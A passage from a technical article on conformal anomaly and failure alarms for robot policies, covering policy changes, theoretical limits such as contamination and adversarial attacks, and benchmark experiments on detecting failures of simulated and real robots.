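If it rejects the action, it draws again. Suppose that at a junction the safe policy goes west with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1, while the improved one goes west with 0.2 and east with 0.8. With $\beta = 2$, the robot always accepts west but accepts east only a quarter of the time, so it ends up going each way equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$, it goes east 20 per cent of the time, and from $\beta = 8$ upwards it follows the improved policy without restriction. (Redrawing raises the probabilities of the accepted actions, so the true likelihood ratio can be larger than $\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 2$, going east becomes five times as likely as under the safe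 policy.)

### Why the choice of policy breaks the guarantee

The weighted guarantee holds for a policy fixed in advance. It can fail if we estimate the risk of every possible cap by reweighting the safe policy's data and then choose the largest cap that looks safe. Using the calibration data to choose the cap favours policies whose risk those data happen to underestimate.

Suppose twenty candidate policies all have a true violation rate of 10 per cent, twice the tolerance of 5 per cent. If the engineer checks each one on 50 equally weighted cases, each has about an 11 per cent chance of looking acceptable, with at most two violations. If the twenty estimates were independent, the probability that at least one candidate would look acceptable would be 91 per cent. Estimates from shared data are not independent, so the actual probability may be lower, but the selection bias remains.

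An earlier method, *conformal risk control*, allows the calibration data to choose a setting, but only if each case's loss falls steadily as the setting becomes more cautious. Prediction sets have this property, because a larger set never misses more. Policies need not. A more cautious mixture may pick a harmful action more often in some situations, and the estimated risk can move up and down as the cap changes:

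| Cap $\beta$ | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4.6% |
| 8 | 9.0% |

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a search for the largest acceptable cap would choose 4, although the estimate there may be low by chance. Prinster and colleagues start from the safe end and stop before the first violation, which gives a cap of 1 in this invented example. They also add a correction for the unknown loss of the next case. They prove a finite-sample bound on the average loss, assuming that the losses are smooth, that the environment stays the same, and that the method has *stability*, meaning that replacing one calibration case should not change the result much. The proof does not require the risk to rise steadily with the cap.

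They tested their methods on three tasks. The first was medical question answering, where the risk was the share of false claims among those the system kept. The generalised search came closer to the chosen risk limit than existing methods and retained more of the true claims. The second was active learning, in which a system chooses which data to collect next and so changes its own data distribution. Conformal policy control provided finite-sample guarantees for this task, where earlier approaches had only asymptotic ones. The third was biological sequence design, where a moderate risk limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

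None of these tasks involved a robot or an anomaly alarm. To apply the method to the delivery robot, engineers could count a false alarm as the loss, keep the threshold fixed, and use the method to determine how far the new policy may depart from the old one. They would need separate data to set the threshold, and over a long delivery the likelihood ratio would again be a product of many factors.

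### What each approach must know

The approaches suit different robots because they require different knowledge:

| Approach | What the engineer must know | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm unchanged | A bound on how much the policies' action probabilities differ | The bound weakens with every step |
| Reweight old episodes | Both policies' probabilities for the recorded actions | Long episodes leave few useful weights |
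| Raise the threshold | A bound on how much the policy change can raise any score | The margin may be so large that the alarm misses most anomalies |
| Cap the new policy | Both policies' action probabilities, and data from a safe policy | The new policy may lose much of its advantage |

All four also require the environment's dynamics to stay the same. In the iterative planner, pedestrians may behave differently when the car does, but their reaction to a given movement must not change. If a cleaner waxes the floor on the night of the update, the transition probabilities no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the weights will be wrong even if the engineer knows both policies exactly.

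For many robots, collecting a new calibration set is simpler. In the example with 100 choices, 1,000 old deliveries were about as useful for calibration as 20 new ones. Nineteen successful deliveries under the new policy are enough to set an alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, without action probabilities or a sensitivity bound. But the robot makes these deliveries without a calibrated alarm, when its makers know least about how the new policy behaves. Until the new set is complete, a person could watch the deliveries, or the robot could use a cautious threshold from one of the methods above.

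## Proofs of what no distribution-free alarm can guarantee

Suppose the makers have collected their new calibration set, so the 5 per cent bound on false alarms holds again for any distribution of normal deliveries. Without further assumptions, no alarm can also guarantee that it will detect most faults, treat every start state equally, cover new behaviour or withstand sabotage.

### A ceiling on detection

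Let $P$ be the distribution of normal deliveries and $Q$ the distribution of deliveries by a robot with a particular fault. The inequality that limited false alarms after a change of policy now limits detection:

$$Q(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

There, a small distance was good news. Here it means that no score, however clever, can detect the fault reliably.

Suppose a loose cable disturbs the camera on 15 per cent of deliveries and has no effect on the rest. The distance is at most 0.15, so an alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags at most 20 per cent of this robot's deliveries. Testing several deliveries together raises this limit. The cable has an 80 per cent chance of disturbing at least one of ten deliveries, so the distance between batches of ten can be as large as 0.8.

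A particular score can do much worse than this ceiling. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any score there are anomalies that it flags exactly as often as normal cases. One can construct such anomalies by changing something that doesn't affect the score, so that its distribution stays the same. For example, suppose the robot's position errors in twenty stretches of corridor are equally likely to be to the left or right, independently of each other. A worn wheel leaves the size of the errors unchanged but makes them all go left. The squared prediction error has the same distribution as before, so a 5 per cent alarm based on it flags 5 per cent of the faulty deliveries. Accumulating these scores over many deliveries doesn't help. But an alarm that sounds when all twenty errors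 go left would catch every faulty delivery, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

Detection can even be worse than chance. A robot that stands still in the corridor is easy to predict, so its prediction error is close to zero and the alarm does not go off. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discuss a well-known case in which image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. They attribute this to errors in the models, but they also show that even a perfect model of normal data does not always give the best detector when normal and anomalous cases overlap.

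Using several scores narrows the blind spot. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the impossibility result for a single statistic and combines several statistics. But some blind spot remains as long as different episodes can have the same values on every score. Splitting a 5 per cent error rate among ten scores also requires at least 199 calibration deliveries.

Learning from more normal data does not fully solve the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a "no free lunch" theorem that if normal and anomalous cases could fall almost anywhere, as long as they don't overlap, no learning method can succeed uniformly across all the possibilities. Roughly, a finite sample leaves many regions empty, and the data doesn't show whether an empty region is anomalous or normal but rare.

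The best way to work within these limits is to specify the fault the alarm should catch. If the engineer can write down its distribution $Q$, the likelihood ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is the score that catches the most cases at any given false-alarm rate, though it may do badly on other faults. If the engineer has recorded failures instead of a formula, they can calibrate the miss rate, as described for whole episodes, but that bound covers only new failures from the same distribution. For example, an alarm calibrated on collisions has no guaranteed miss rate for parcels that go to the wrong office.

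### The same error rate in every state

As an earlier section noted, if a tenth of deliveries go to the fourth floor, an alarm can meet its 5 per cent bound by flagging half of those and no others. People on the fourth floor will soon learn to ignore the alarm, and it is useless on the other floors. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* gives a similar example of a predictor that errs for 10 per cent of men and no women. Neither group would accept 5 per cent as its error rate.

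Could an alarm keep to 5 per cent in every state separately? Let $x$ be the exact circumstances in which a delivery starts, such as position and battery charge, and let $y$ be what happens next. We would like the false-alarm rate given $x$ to be at most $\alpha$ for practically every $x$, whatever the distribution of normal deliveries. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful method can achieve this when $x$ varies continuously, and Vovk's paper contains a version of their result. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues carries over to alarms:

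1. Pick any start $x$ and any outcome $y$, however strange. For instance, the robot starts with a charge of exactly 73.218 per cent and drives down the stairs.
2. Imagine a second building where a small share $\varepsilon$ of normal deliveries consists of exactly this case, and the rest follow the original distribution $P$. In that building, driving down the stairs is the normal outcome from $x$, so the alarm may flag it with probability at most $\alpha$.
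3. A calibration set of $n$ deliveries from the second building contains the strange case with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. Otherwise it looks just like a set from the first. In the first building, the alarm therefore flags the strange case with probability at most $\alpha + n\varepsilon$.
4. This holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the probability is at most $\alpha$.

An alarm that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent in every state therefore misses each anomaly at least 95 per cent of the time, which is no better than sounding at random. This holds even in simple, well-behaved buildings, because the argument works for any $P$ under which no exact start ever repeats. If the robot has only a few possible starts, each one recurs in the calibration data and the limit no longer applies.

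A weaker guarantee applies the bound only to groups that make up at least a share $\delta$ of deliveries. Running the whole alarm at the stricter level $\alpha\delta$ achieves this, because a group with share at least $\delta$ and a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$ would by itself push the overall rate above $\alpha\delta$. For $\alpha = 5$ per cent and $\delta = 10$ per cent, the alarm must run at 0.5 per cent, which requires at least 199 calibration deliveries and makes it miss more anomalies. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved that, for the length of prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better than this simple approach if it has to cover every conceivable group with share at least $\delta$.

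Restricting the groups can avoid this negative result. Barber and colleagues consider, for example, all sets of start states that lie within some distance of a centre. Their method gives each state the highest threshold among the large groups that contain it, which works well if a state consists of a few numbers and there are plenty of data. But if a state has at least $2n+1$ numbers, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set, the negative result again applies to methods that must work for all exchangeable data. For a camera image with 10,000 pixels, it applies whenever the calibration set has fewer than 5,000 cases.

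The simplest version uses a few separate groups fixed in advance, such as the floors of the building. The alarm compares each new delivery only with calibration deliveries to the same floor. Deliveries to the same floor are exchangeable, so the rank argument works within each floor. In the example, the fourth floor gets a higher threshold, and its false-alarm rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent. The other floors get a lower threshold, and the alarm starts to detect anomalies there.

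A 5 per cent alarm can't sound for a group until that group has nineteen calibration deliveries of its own. A floor that receives a tenth of all deliveries will have nineteen after about 190 in total, and one that receives a hundredth will have them after about 1,900. The guarantee is still only an average within each floor, so one wing could account for most of that floor's false alarms.

Other methods compromise between a single threshold and separate groups. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several relaxed guarantees, including one that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) constructs p-values for cases that are unusual only in their context, such as a speed that is normal in the corridor but not in a doorway. These p-values are valid for finite samples, but by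 the theorem above, they couldn't detect anything if they were valid in every state.

### Behaviour the old policy never showed

Likelihood-ratio weighting fails if the new robot uses the east corridor and the old one never did, because the ratio is undefined there. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which extended conformal prediction to weighted data, requires the ratio to be known or accurately estimated from a large sample of new inputs. More new inputs can show that the new robot uses the east corridor, but there are still no old scores from there to reweight.

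No other correction can fill the gap using only old deliveries. Suppose the new policy takes the east corridor on 80 per cent of deliveries, and let $y$ be any set of sensor readings it could record there. In some possible building, $y$ is what a normal trip through the corridor always produces. The old deliveries never went there, so they would look the same in that building as in the real one, and the calibrated alarm flags $y$ with the same probability in both. Call this probability $a$. In the other building, the false-alarm rate is at least $0.8a$, so a 5 per cent guarantee requires

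$$a \le \frac{0.05}{0.8} = 6.25\%.$$

In the real building, $y$ might be a crash, and the alarm would catch it at most 6.25 per cent of the time. If we use the weighted p-value and treat the ratio for an east-corridor delivery as infinite, the p-value is 1 and the alarm never sounds for that delivery.

Small amounts of new behaviour are easier to handle. If only 3 per cent of the new policy's deliveries use the east corridor, the alarm can flag all of them and have 2 percentage points left for the rest. The engineer calibrates the alarm for the remaining 97 per cent at $0.02/0.97$, or about 2.1 per cent. To do this, the engineer must know that the east corridor's share won't exceed 3 per cent.

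Otherwise the engineer needs data from the corridor or a policy that stays out of it. A cap on the likelihood ratio keeps the policy out automatically, because it rejects any action that the safe policy never takes. The engineer could also plan ahead and have the old robot take the east corridor occasionally. If the old robot took it on 2 per cent of deliveries and the new one takes it on 80 per cent, the ratio is 40 for an east delivery and about 0.2 for any other. A log of 1,000 old deliveries is then about as informative as 31 deliveries by the new robot, which is enough for a 5 per cent alarm but not a very precise one.

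### Attackers who change what the robot records

An attacker could defeat the alarm by replaying the sensor data of an ordinary delivery while carrying the parcel out of the building. The alarm then receives data with exactly the same distribution as in normal deliveries, so the total variation distance is zero and a 5 per cent alarm detects the theft at most 5 per cent of the time. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it only limits how often the alarm goes off on normal deliveries.

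An attacker can also break that guarantee by tampering with normal deliveries, for instance by putting a sticker on a wall that confuses the camera. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that an altered input is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration data. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard conformal prediction loses its coverage even when the attacker can make only limited changes to each input.

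Their remedy was *randomised smoothing*, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the input so that a small change to the input has only a limited effect on the average. Later methods use networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate, or software that verifies the worst case for a given network. One method from 2025 uses only one noisy copy of each input, so it needs much less computation.

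A known limit on the attacker's influence also limits how far the attacker can shift the score. Raising the alarm's threshold by this maximum shift preserves the bound on false alarms, just as it did after a change of policy. Lowering the threshold by the same amount ensures that an anomaly whose true score exceeds the original threshold still sets off the alarm after the attacker disguises it. One threshold can't do both, and the lower one causes more false alarms on ordinary days. Neither adjustment helps against the replayed recording, because the recording replaces all the data, which isn't a small change.

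### Anomalies in the calibration set

It may be easier to attack the calibration set than the robot. Bates and colleagues, like most work on conformal alarms, assume that it contains only normal cases. Take 99 calibration deliveries and a nominal rate of 5 per cent, and suppose five of the 99 have scores higher than any new delivery could reach. Every new delivery then has a p-value of at least

$$\frac{1+5}{99+1} = 0.06,$$

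so the alarm can never go off. With only nineteen deliveries, a single extreme score is enough. Smaller numbers already make the alarm less sensitive, as its false-alarm rate shows:

| Extreme scores among 99 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0% |

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, prove the general version for large samples. If the share of contaminated calibration cases is below $\alpha$, they can shift the threshold only by a limited amount. Once the share reaches $\alpha$, the threshold can become arbitrarily high. The lower an alarm's target false-alarm rate, therefore, the less contamination it takes to silence it.

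Unusually *low* scores do less harm. Five of them among the 99 raise the false-alarm rate only from 5 to 5.3 per cent. If a share $\delta$ of the calibration data is contaminated, running the alarm at $\alpha(1-\delta)$ restores the bound. Zhang, Zhang and He show that for large samples no milder correction works in every case. But this correction makes the alarm harder to trigger, so it doesn't help when high scores have already stopped the alarm from firing.

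Contamination needs no attacker. An engineer may simply overlook a few bad deliveries in the log. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that if such cases tend to score higher than normal ones, the false-alarm bound still holds, but the alarm detects less. Deleting the highest scores to compensate is a mistake, because some of them belong to normal deliveries and the threshold then ends up too low. Their method, Label-Trim, has a person check the cases with the highest scores and removes only the confirmed anomalies. They tested it on six sets of images at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, with 50 cases checked. The table gives averages over the six sets:

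| Anomalies in the calibration data | False alarms, data left as they are | False alarms, highest scores deleted | False alarms, Label-Trim | Detections with Label-Trim, relative to data left as they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times |

A small clean calibration set built from the same 50 checks detected nothing, because 50 cases are too few for a 1 per cent alarm. The proof for Label-Trim assumes that a person checks at most $\alpha(n+1)$ cases. For 99 deliveries and a 5 per cent alarm, that limit is five recordings, just enough to find the five extreme scores that would have kept the alarm from sounding. The bound on false alarms then rises by about one percentage point.

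Methods against deliberate poisoning assume a limit on what the attacker can change. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), the attacker can alter at most $k$ calibration cases, each by a limited amount, and the method accounts for the worst shift in the threshold this could cause. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also allow the attacker to add and delete cases. They divide the calibration data into parts, calibrate on each part and take a vote. Adding or deleting one case affects only one part, so they can certify that a given prediction will stay the same if the attacker makes no more than a certain number of changes.

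Voting can raise too many false alarms when a robot has few calibration deliveries. Scholten and Günnemann set the number of votes needed for an alarm as if the parts erred independently, but all the parts judge the same new case. With seven parts of nineteen deliveries each and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, their rule requires two votes. A direct calculation for exchangeable scores without ties gives a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent, even on clean data. In their image experiments, which had far more calibration data, coverage on clean data held up.

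## Experiments on altered environments and failing policies

The proofs guarantee a limit on false alarms, but they don't show how many anomalies a detector catches, how soon it catches them, or whether the realised false-alarm rate stays near the nominal one in practice. Researchers have studied these questions with two kinds of experiment. In one, they alter a simulator, for example by changing gravity, and check whether the detector reacts. In the other, they run a trained policy, label each episode as a success or failure, and check whether the alarm tells the two apart.

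### Altered gravity, mass and actions

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro proposed an early test of the first kind in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They changed the physical parameters of standard simulators, or corrupted the observations when the policy worked from images, and compared three ways of measuring uncertainty. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, detected the changes best.

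Prashant and colleagues adapted this and other benchmarks to test a detector with a conformal threshold. The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress the next state into a short code and then reconstruct it, with the current state as context. The networks learn from transitions produced by the finished policy, so they reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error.

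The experiments used 2,000 episodes of each of four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on four legs, controlling a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, 1,000 episodes used the unchanged simulator, 500 added random disturbances to the actions, and 500 used random physical parameters. For the pendulum, gravity ranged from 0.1 to 50, compared with 10 in training, and mass from 0.1 to 10, compared with 1.

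Their measure of success is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the autoencoders with the best older detector in each column.

| Task | Changed physics, autoencoders | Changed physics, best rival | Disturbed actions, autoencoders | Disturbed actions, best rival |
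|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The autoencoders lead in only three of the eight comparisons, but they have the best average over both kinds of change on all four tasks because the other methods are less consistent. For example, the method that did best on disturbed actions in three of the tasks was close to chance when the walker's physics changed.

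These numbers also depend on how much each environment was altered. The altered values are drawn at random from ranges that include the training values, so some "altered" episodes hardly differ from normal ones, and no detector can reliably flag those. An AUC of 0.75 may therefore reflect many barely altered episodes as well as a mediocre anomaly score.

### A detection guarantee that needs another assumption

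Prashant and colleagues also state that their detector guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$ for a chosen $\delta$. To calibrate it, they run the policy for $M$ steps in the normal simulator, pool the $5M$ reconstruction errors, and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position $\delta \times 5M$. The detector flags a transition if all five of its errors are at or above this threshold.

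All the calibration transitions are normal, so we can't tell from them how anomalous transitions will score. A detection rate follows only if we also assume that, for each autoencoder, anomalous errors exceed any given threshold at least as often as normal errors do.

Even then, the guarantee is weak. With a single autoencoder and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is so low that 95 per cent of normal errors exceed it. Under the added assumption, at least 95 per cent of anomalous errors exceed it too, but flagging 95 per cent of all transitions at random would meet the same guarantee.

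With five autoencoders, the detector flags a transition only when all five errors reach the threshold. On average, 5 per cent of each network's normal errors fall below it, so at most 25 per cent of normal transitions have at least one error below it. The detector therefore flags between 75 and 95 per cent of normal transitions. By the same calculation, the guaranteed detection rate for anomalous transitions is only 75 per cent instead of 95. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use several autoencoders to reduce them. But each extra autoencoder can also cause the detector to miss more anomalous transitions.

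The added assumption can fail, as with the robot that stands still and is therefore easy to predict. Pooling successive steps is a smaller problem because, although the steps aren't exchangeable, this usually shifts the average rate only slightly in a long recording.

The experiments don't show whether the guarantee holds, because they report AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank and not on the threshold. Testing the guarantee would require fixing $\delta$ and counting how often the detector raises an alarm on altered episodes. It would also help to measure the false-alarm rate at the same $\delta$.

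### The faults that detectors miss

*OOD-RL-Bench*, the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, compares detectors fault by fault, using one trained policy on the spacecraft task. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then ran 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Episodes last up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it. They again compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free twin episode.

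The table lists the detector with the highest AUC for each fault. The fourth column shows how many normal steps that detector would flag if its threshold were set low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. The last column shows how many steps the detector took to raise an alarm at its own threshold, counted as 334 if it never did.

| Fault | Best detector | AUC | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
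|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | statistics of recent readings | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Exaggerated movements | prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
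| Stuck engine control | density of normal states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradually exaggerated movements | prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only while the main engine fires | prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The first four faults are easy to detect because the readings look wrong. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary state that arrives too late. The last fault is hard to detect because it comes and goes, and only a detector that takes the action into account can find the pattern. To catch 95 per cent of faulty steps for either of these last two faults, an operator using any of the eight detectors would have to accept alarms on more than three quarters of normal steps.

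The prediction-error detector had the best average AUC, 0.87, but also the longest average delay, 272 of 334 steps. It never raised an alarm for the last fault. Its threshold is the highest score among held-out normal steps, and most faulty steps score higher than their normal counterparts but stay below that threshold. The maximum-score method has the same problem when its 5 per cent threshold is set from nineteen episodes.

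The other detectors mostly use a high percentile of normal scores as the threshold and raise alarms sooner, but early alarms aren't always useful. For delayed readings, the fastest detector took 73 steps on average, but its AUC was 0.53, so many of its alarms were probably due to chance. For exaggerated movements, the detector based on statistics of recent readings had an AUC of 0.90 and raised an alarm after 27 steps, which is clearly better than waiting 297.

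Such results depend heavily on the size of the fault the engineers inject. When Mittag and colleagues made every movement 15 per cent larger than normal, the prediction-error detector had an AUC of 0.61. When they made every movement 120 per cent larger, the AUC rose to 0.93, the figure in the table. A single detection rate for "changed dynamics" therefore means little without the size of the change.

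The first four faults in the table and the delayed readings were added to the recording after the episode ended, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings. A real robot with a noisy sensor would also steer differently, which might make the fault easier or harder to detect. The other four faults acted during the episode. When the control stuck, the best detector responded to the unusual places the spacecraft ended up in. It has no information about the engine, so an engineer can't use it to find out what broke.

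### Policies that fail on their own

The second kind of experiment uses a policy that sometimes fails. Most of these studies train the policy by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns a task by copying recorded human demonstrations. The engineers run the policy many times, calibrate the alarm on some of the successes, and test it on the remaining episodes.

Xu and colleagues compared nine anomaly scores in this way, including two from earlier failure detectors. Their proposed score uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The network places familiar observations near the centre of the Gaussian and unfamiliar ones further out, so the score is the squared distance from the centre.

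They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two real tasks, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They also made the tasks harder. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 centimetres partway through an episode. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning cloth with one of a new colour. Moving the camera in the hammer task reduced one policy's success rate from 85 to 63 per cent.

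The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. With the best score for each setting, it averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. If the false-alarm rate were exactly the nominal 5 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent would mean that the alarm catches 57 per cent of failures. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the test results.

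On average, the best alarms came before a successful episode would have ended. This makes them much more useful than alarms from the score by Agia and colleagues, which compares overlapping plans and, in nearly all simulated settings, triggered alarms only after that point. The new score also takes about 0.04 seconds to compute per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for the older one, which requires sampling 256 plans each time.

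When the real robot's surroundings changed but the threshold was still calibrated to the original conditions, most scores raised false alarms on far too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues note that these successes were often slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Relabeling them would improve the measured error rates but leave the alarms unchanged. They also propose recalibrating on successes from the changed setting, which requires knowing about the change and collecting new successes first.

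### Quantiles without the finite-sample correction

Part of the gap between nominal and realised rates can come from the calibration formula itself. Xu and colleagues set the width of their band with the ordinary 95 per cent quantile of the calibration deviations and leave out the correction for the new episode. If we take this quantile to be the smallest deviation with at least 95 per cent of the others at or below it, we can calculate the false-alarm rate it really guarantees:

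| Experiment | Episodes that set the band's width | Rate guaranteed by the ordinary quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, faster type of policy | 523 to 693 | 5.0 to 5.2% |
| Simulation, slower type of policy | 70 to 90 | 5.5 to 6.0% |
| Real robot | 12 to 23 | 5.3 to 8.3% |

The missing correction makes little difference in simulation, but on the real robot the guaranteed rate can be well above 5 per cent. It is highest for the largest of the robot calibration sets, where the threshold is the second-largest of 23 deviations.

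When Xu and colleagues varied the nominal rate between 1 and 10 per cent, detections and false alarms changed as expected in simulation but much less on the real robot. The robot's calibration sets had so few episodes that changing the rate often left the threshold at the same calibration value.

### Alarms that give early warning

Römer and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to get alarms before a failure. Their detector raises an alarm only when its observation and action scores are both high. They calibrated it on 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real-robot task. They averaged their results over ten nominal rates from 1 to 10 per cent, so the average nominal rate is 5.5 per cent.

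| Task | Calibration episodes | Test episodes | Successes flagged | Failures detected | Time of alarm, as a share of the longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 50 | 400 | 43% | 75% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 50 | 800 | 38% | 84% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 50 | 300 | 56% | 98% | 32% |
| Folding a rope (real robot) | 10 | 20 | 30% | 100% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 10 | 20 | 7% | 100% | 27% |

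On average, the alarm flagged 35 per cent of successes, more than six times the average nominal rate. This is partly because these results use the separate threshold for each time step, which has no guarantee for a whole episode. But the constant threshold and the band also flagged too many successes, 13 and 16 per cent respectively.

Another reason, according to Römer and colleagues, is that the guarantee covers only successes under the original conditions. They changed the block sizes and target positions in three quarters of the sorting and stacking episodes, and they changed the conditions in all the real-robot episodes. They also suspect that using more calibration data and keeping it separate from the data used to train the scores would help.

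The calibration sets are also small. With ten episodes, a constant conformal threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below $1/11$, or 9.1 per cent, so it can achieve only the last of the ten nominal rates.

The early alarms depend on the more sensitive threshold, which triggered an alarm on average after 30 per cent of the longest episode's length, compared with 45 per cent for the constant threshold and 47 per cent for the band. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better at detecting failures than at predicting them. They would still prefer a more cautious detector in a warehouse, where a person has to check every alarm, but in surgery an early warning may justify more false alarms.

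These times were measured from the start of the episode, not from the moment things went wrong, so some early detections may be lucky. An alarm that sounded at random on 35 per cent of episodes would also catch 35 per cent of failures, often long before anything had happened. The real detector did much better than this, but the early times include some chance alarms.

Requiring both scores to be high reduced false alarms. This rule caught 92 per cent of failures and flagged 35 per cent of successes, while the action score alone caught the same share of failures but flagged 44 per cent of successes. Sounding the alarm when *either* score was high caught every failure with the sensitive threshold, but it also flagged 95 per cent of successes.

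Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the length of the averaging window by how well they performed across all the tasks. They did the same for the rival detectors, so the comparison is fair. But an engineer with a new task can't choose settings this way and should expect somewhat worse results.

### A surgical robot calibrated on nineteen episodes

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, followed the conformal procedure more closely. They trained policies for four tasks that resemble steps in surgery. Two were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt). For each task, they set aside nineteen successful episodes solely to calibrate the alarm. At a nominal false-alarm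 rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the highest score in any of those episodes.

Their score also measures distance from the centre of a Gaussian distribution, but takes the context into account. The network takes four recent camera images and the four actions that followed, and learns which image should come next if all goes well. The score is high if the actual next image doesn't fit. They compared this score with several others on 320 failed and 80 successful episodes. All the scores in the table except the last use a conformal threshold from the same nineteen episodes per task. These scores, except for the entropy of the planned actions, use images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

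| Score | Successes flagged | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| New image, given recent images and actions | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| New image, given recent images only | 3.8% | 83.4% |
| Distance score adapted from Xu and colleagues | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Observation score adapted from Römer and colleagues | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| Entropy of the planned actions | 0% | 29.4% |
| Error of a single predicted image | 7.5% | 19.7% |
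| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0% | 4.1% |
| Vision-language model, no calibration | 16.2% | 17.8% |

All seven calibrated scores have the same theoretical bound on false alarms, but their detection rates range from 4 to 96 per cent. Three of them use the same trained network and differ only in how they turn its output into a number. A network's uncertainty about its prediction was almost useless here, probably because it doesn't depend on whether the prediction came true.

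Detection depended as much on the camera's position as on the score. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the best score in the table detected only 46 per cent of failures. Most mistakes happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows up close.

Knowing the actions helps when an image is normal in itself but the robot should have moved. When the researchers froze the camera during the shunt task, the full score detected nine of ten episodes, and the version without actions detected two. (Huang and colleagues point out that a simple check for repeated images may be enough to catch this fault.)

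This study also measured delays from the onset of each failure. Three people marked the onsets, except for failures induced in simulation, which kept their original labels. Alarms before the onset didn't count as detections. Among detected failures, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the onset on average. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place. These results show how quickly a surgeon could react to a failure, but not whether the alarm can warn of one in advance.

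### What eighty successes can show

Two false alarms in 80 successes is a realised rate of 2.5 per cent, below the nominal 5 per cent. If the thresholds are treated as fixed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7 to 8.7 per cent. Both false alarms occurred in the ring task, where the realised rate was 10 per cent.

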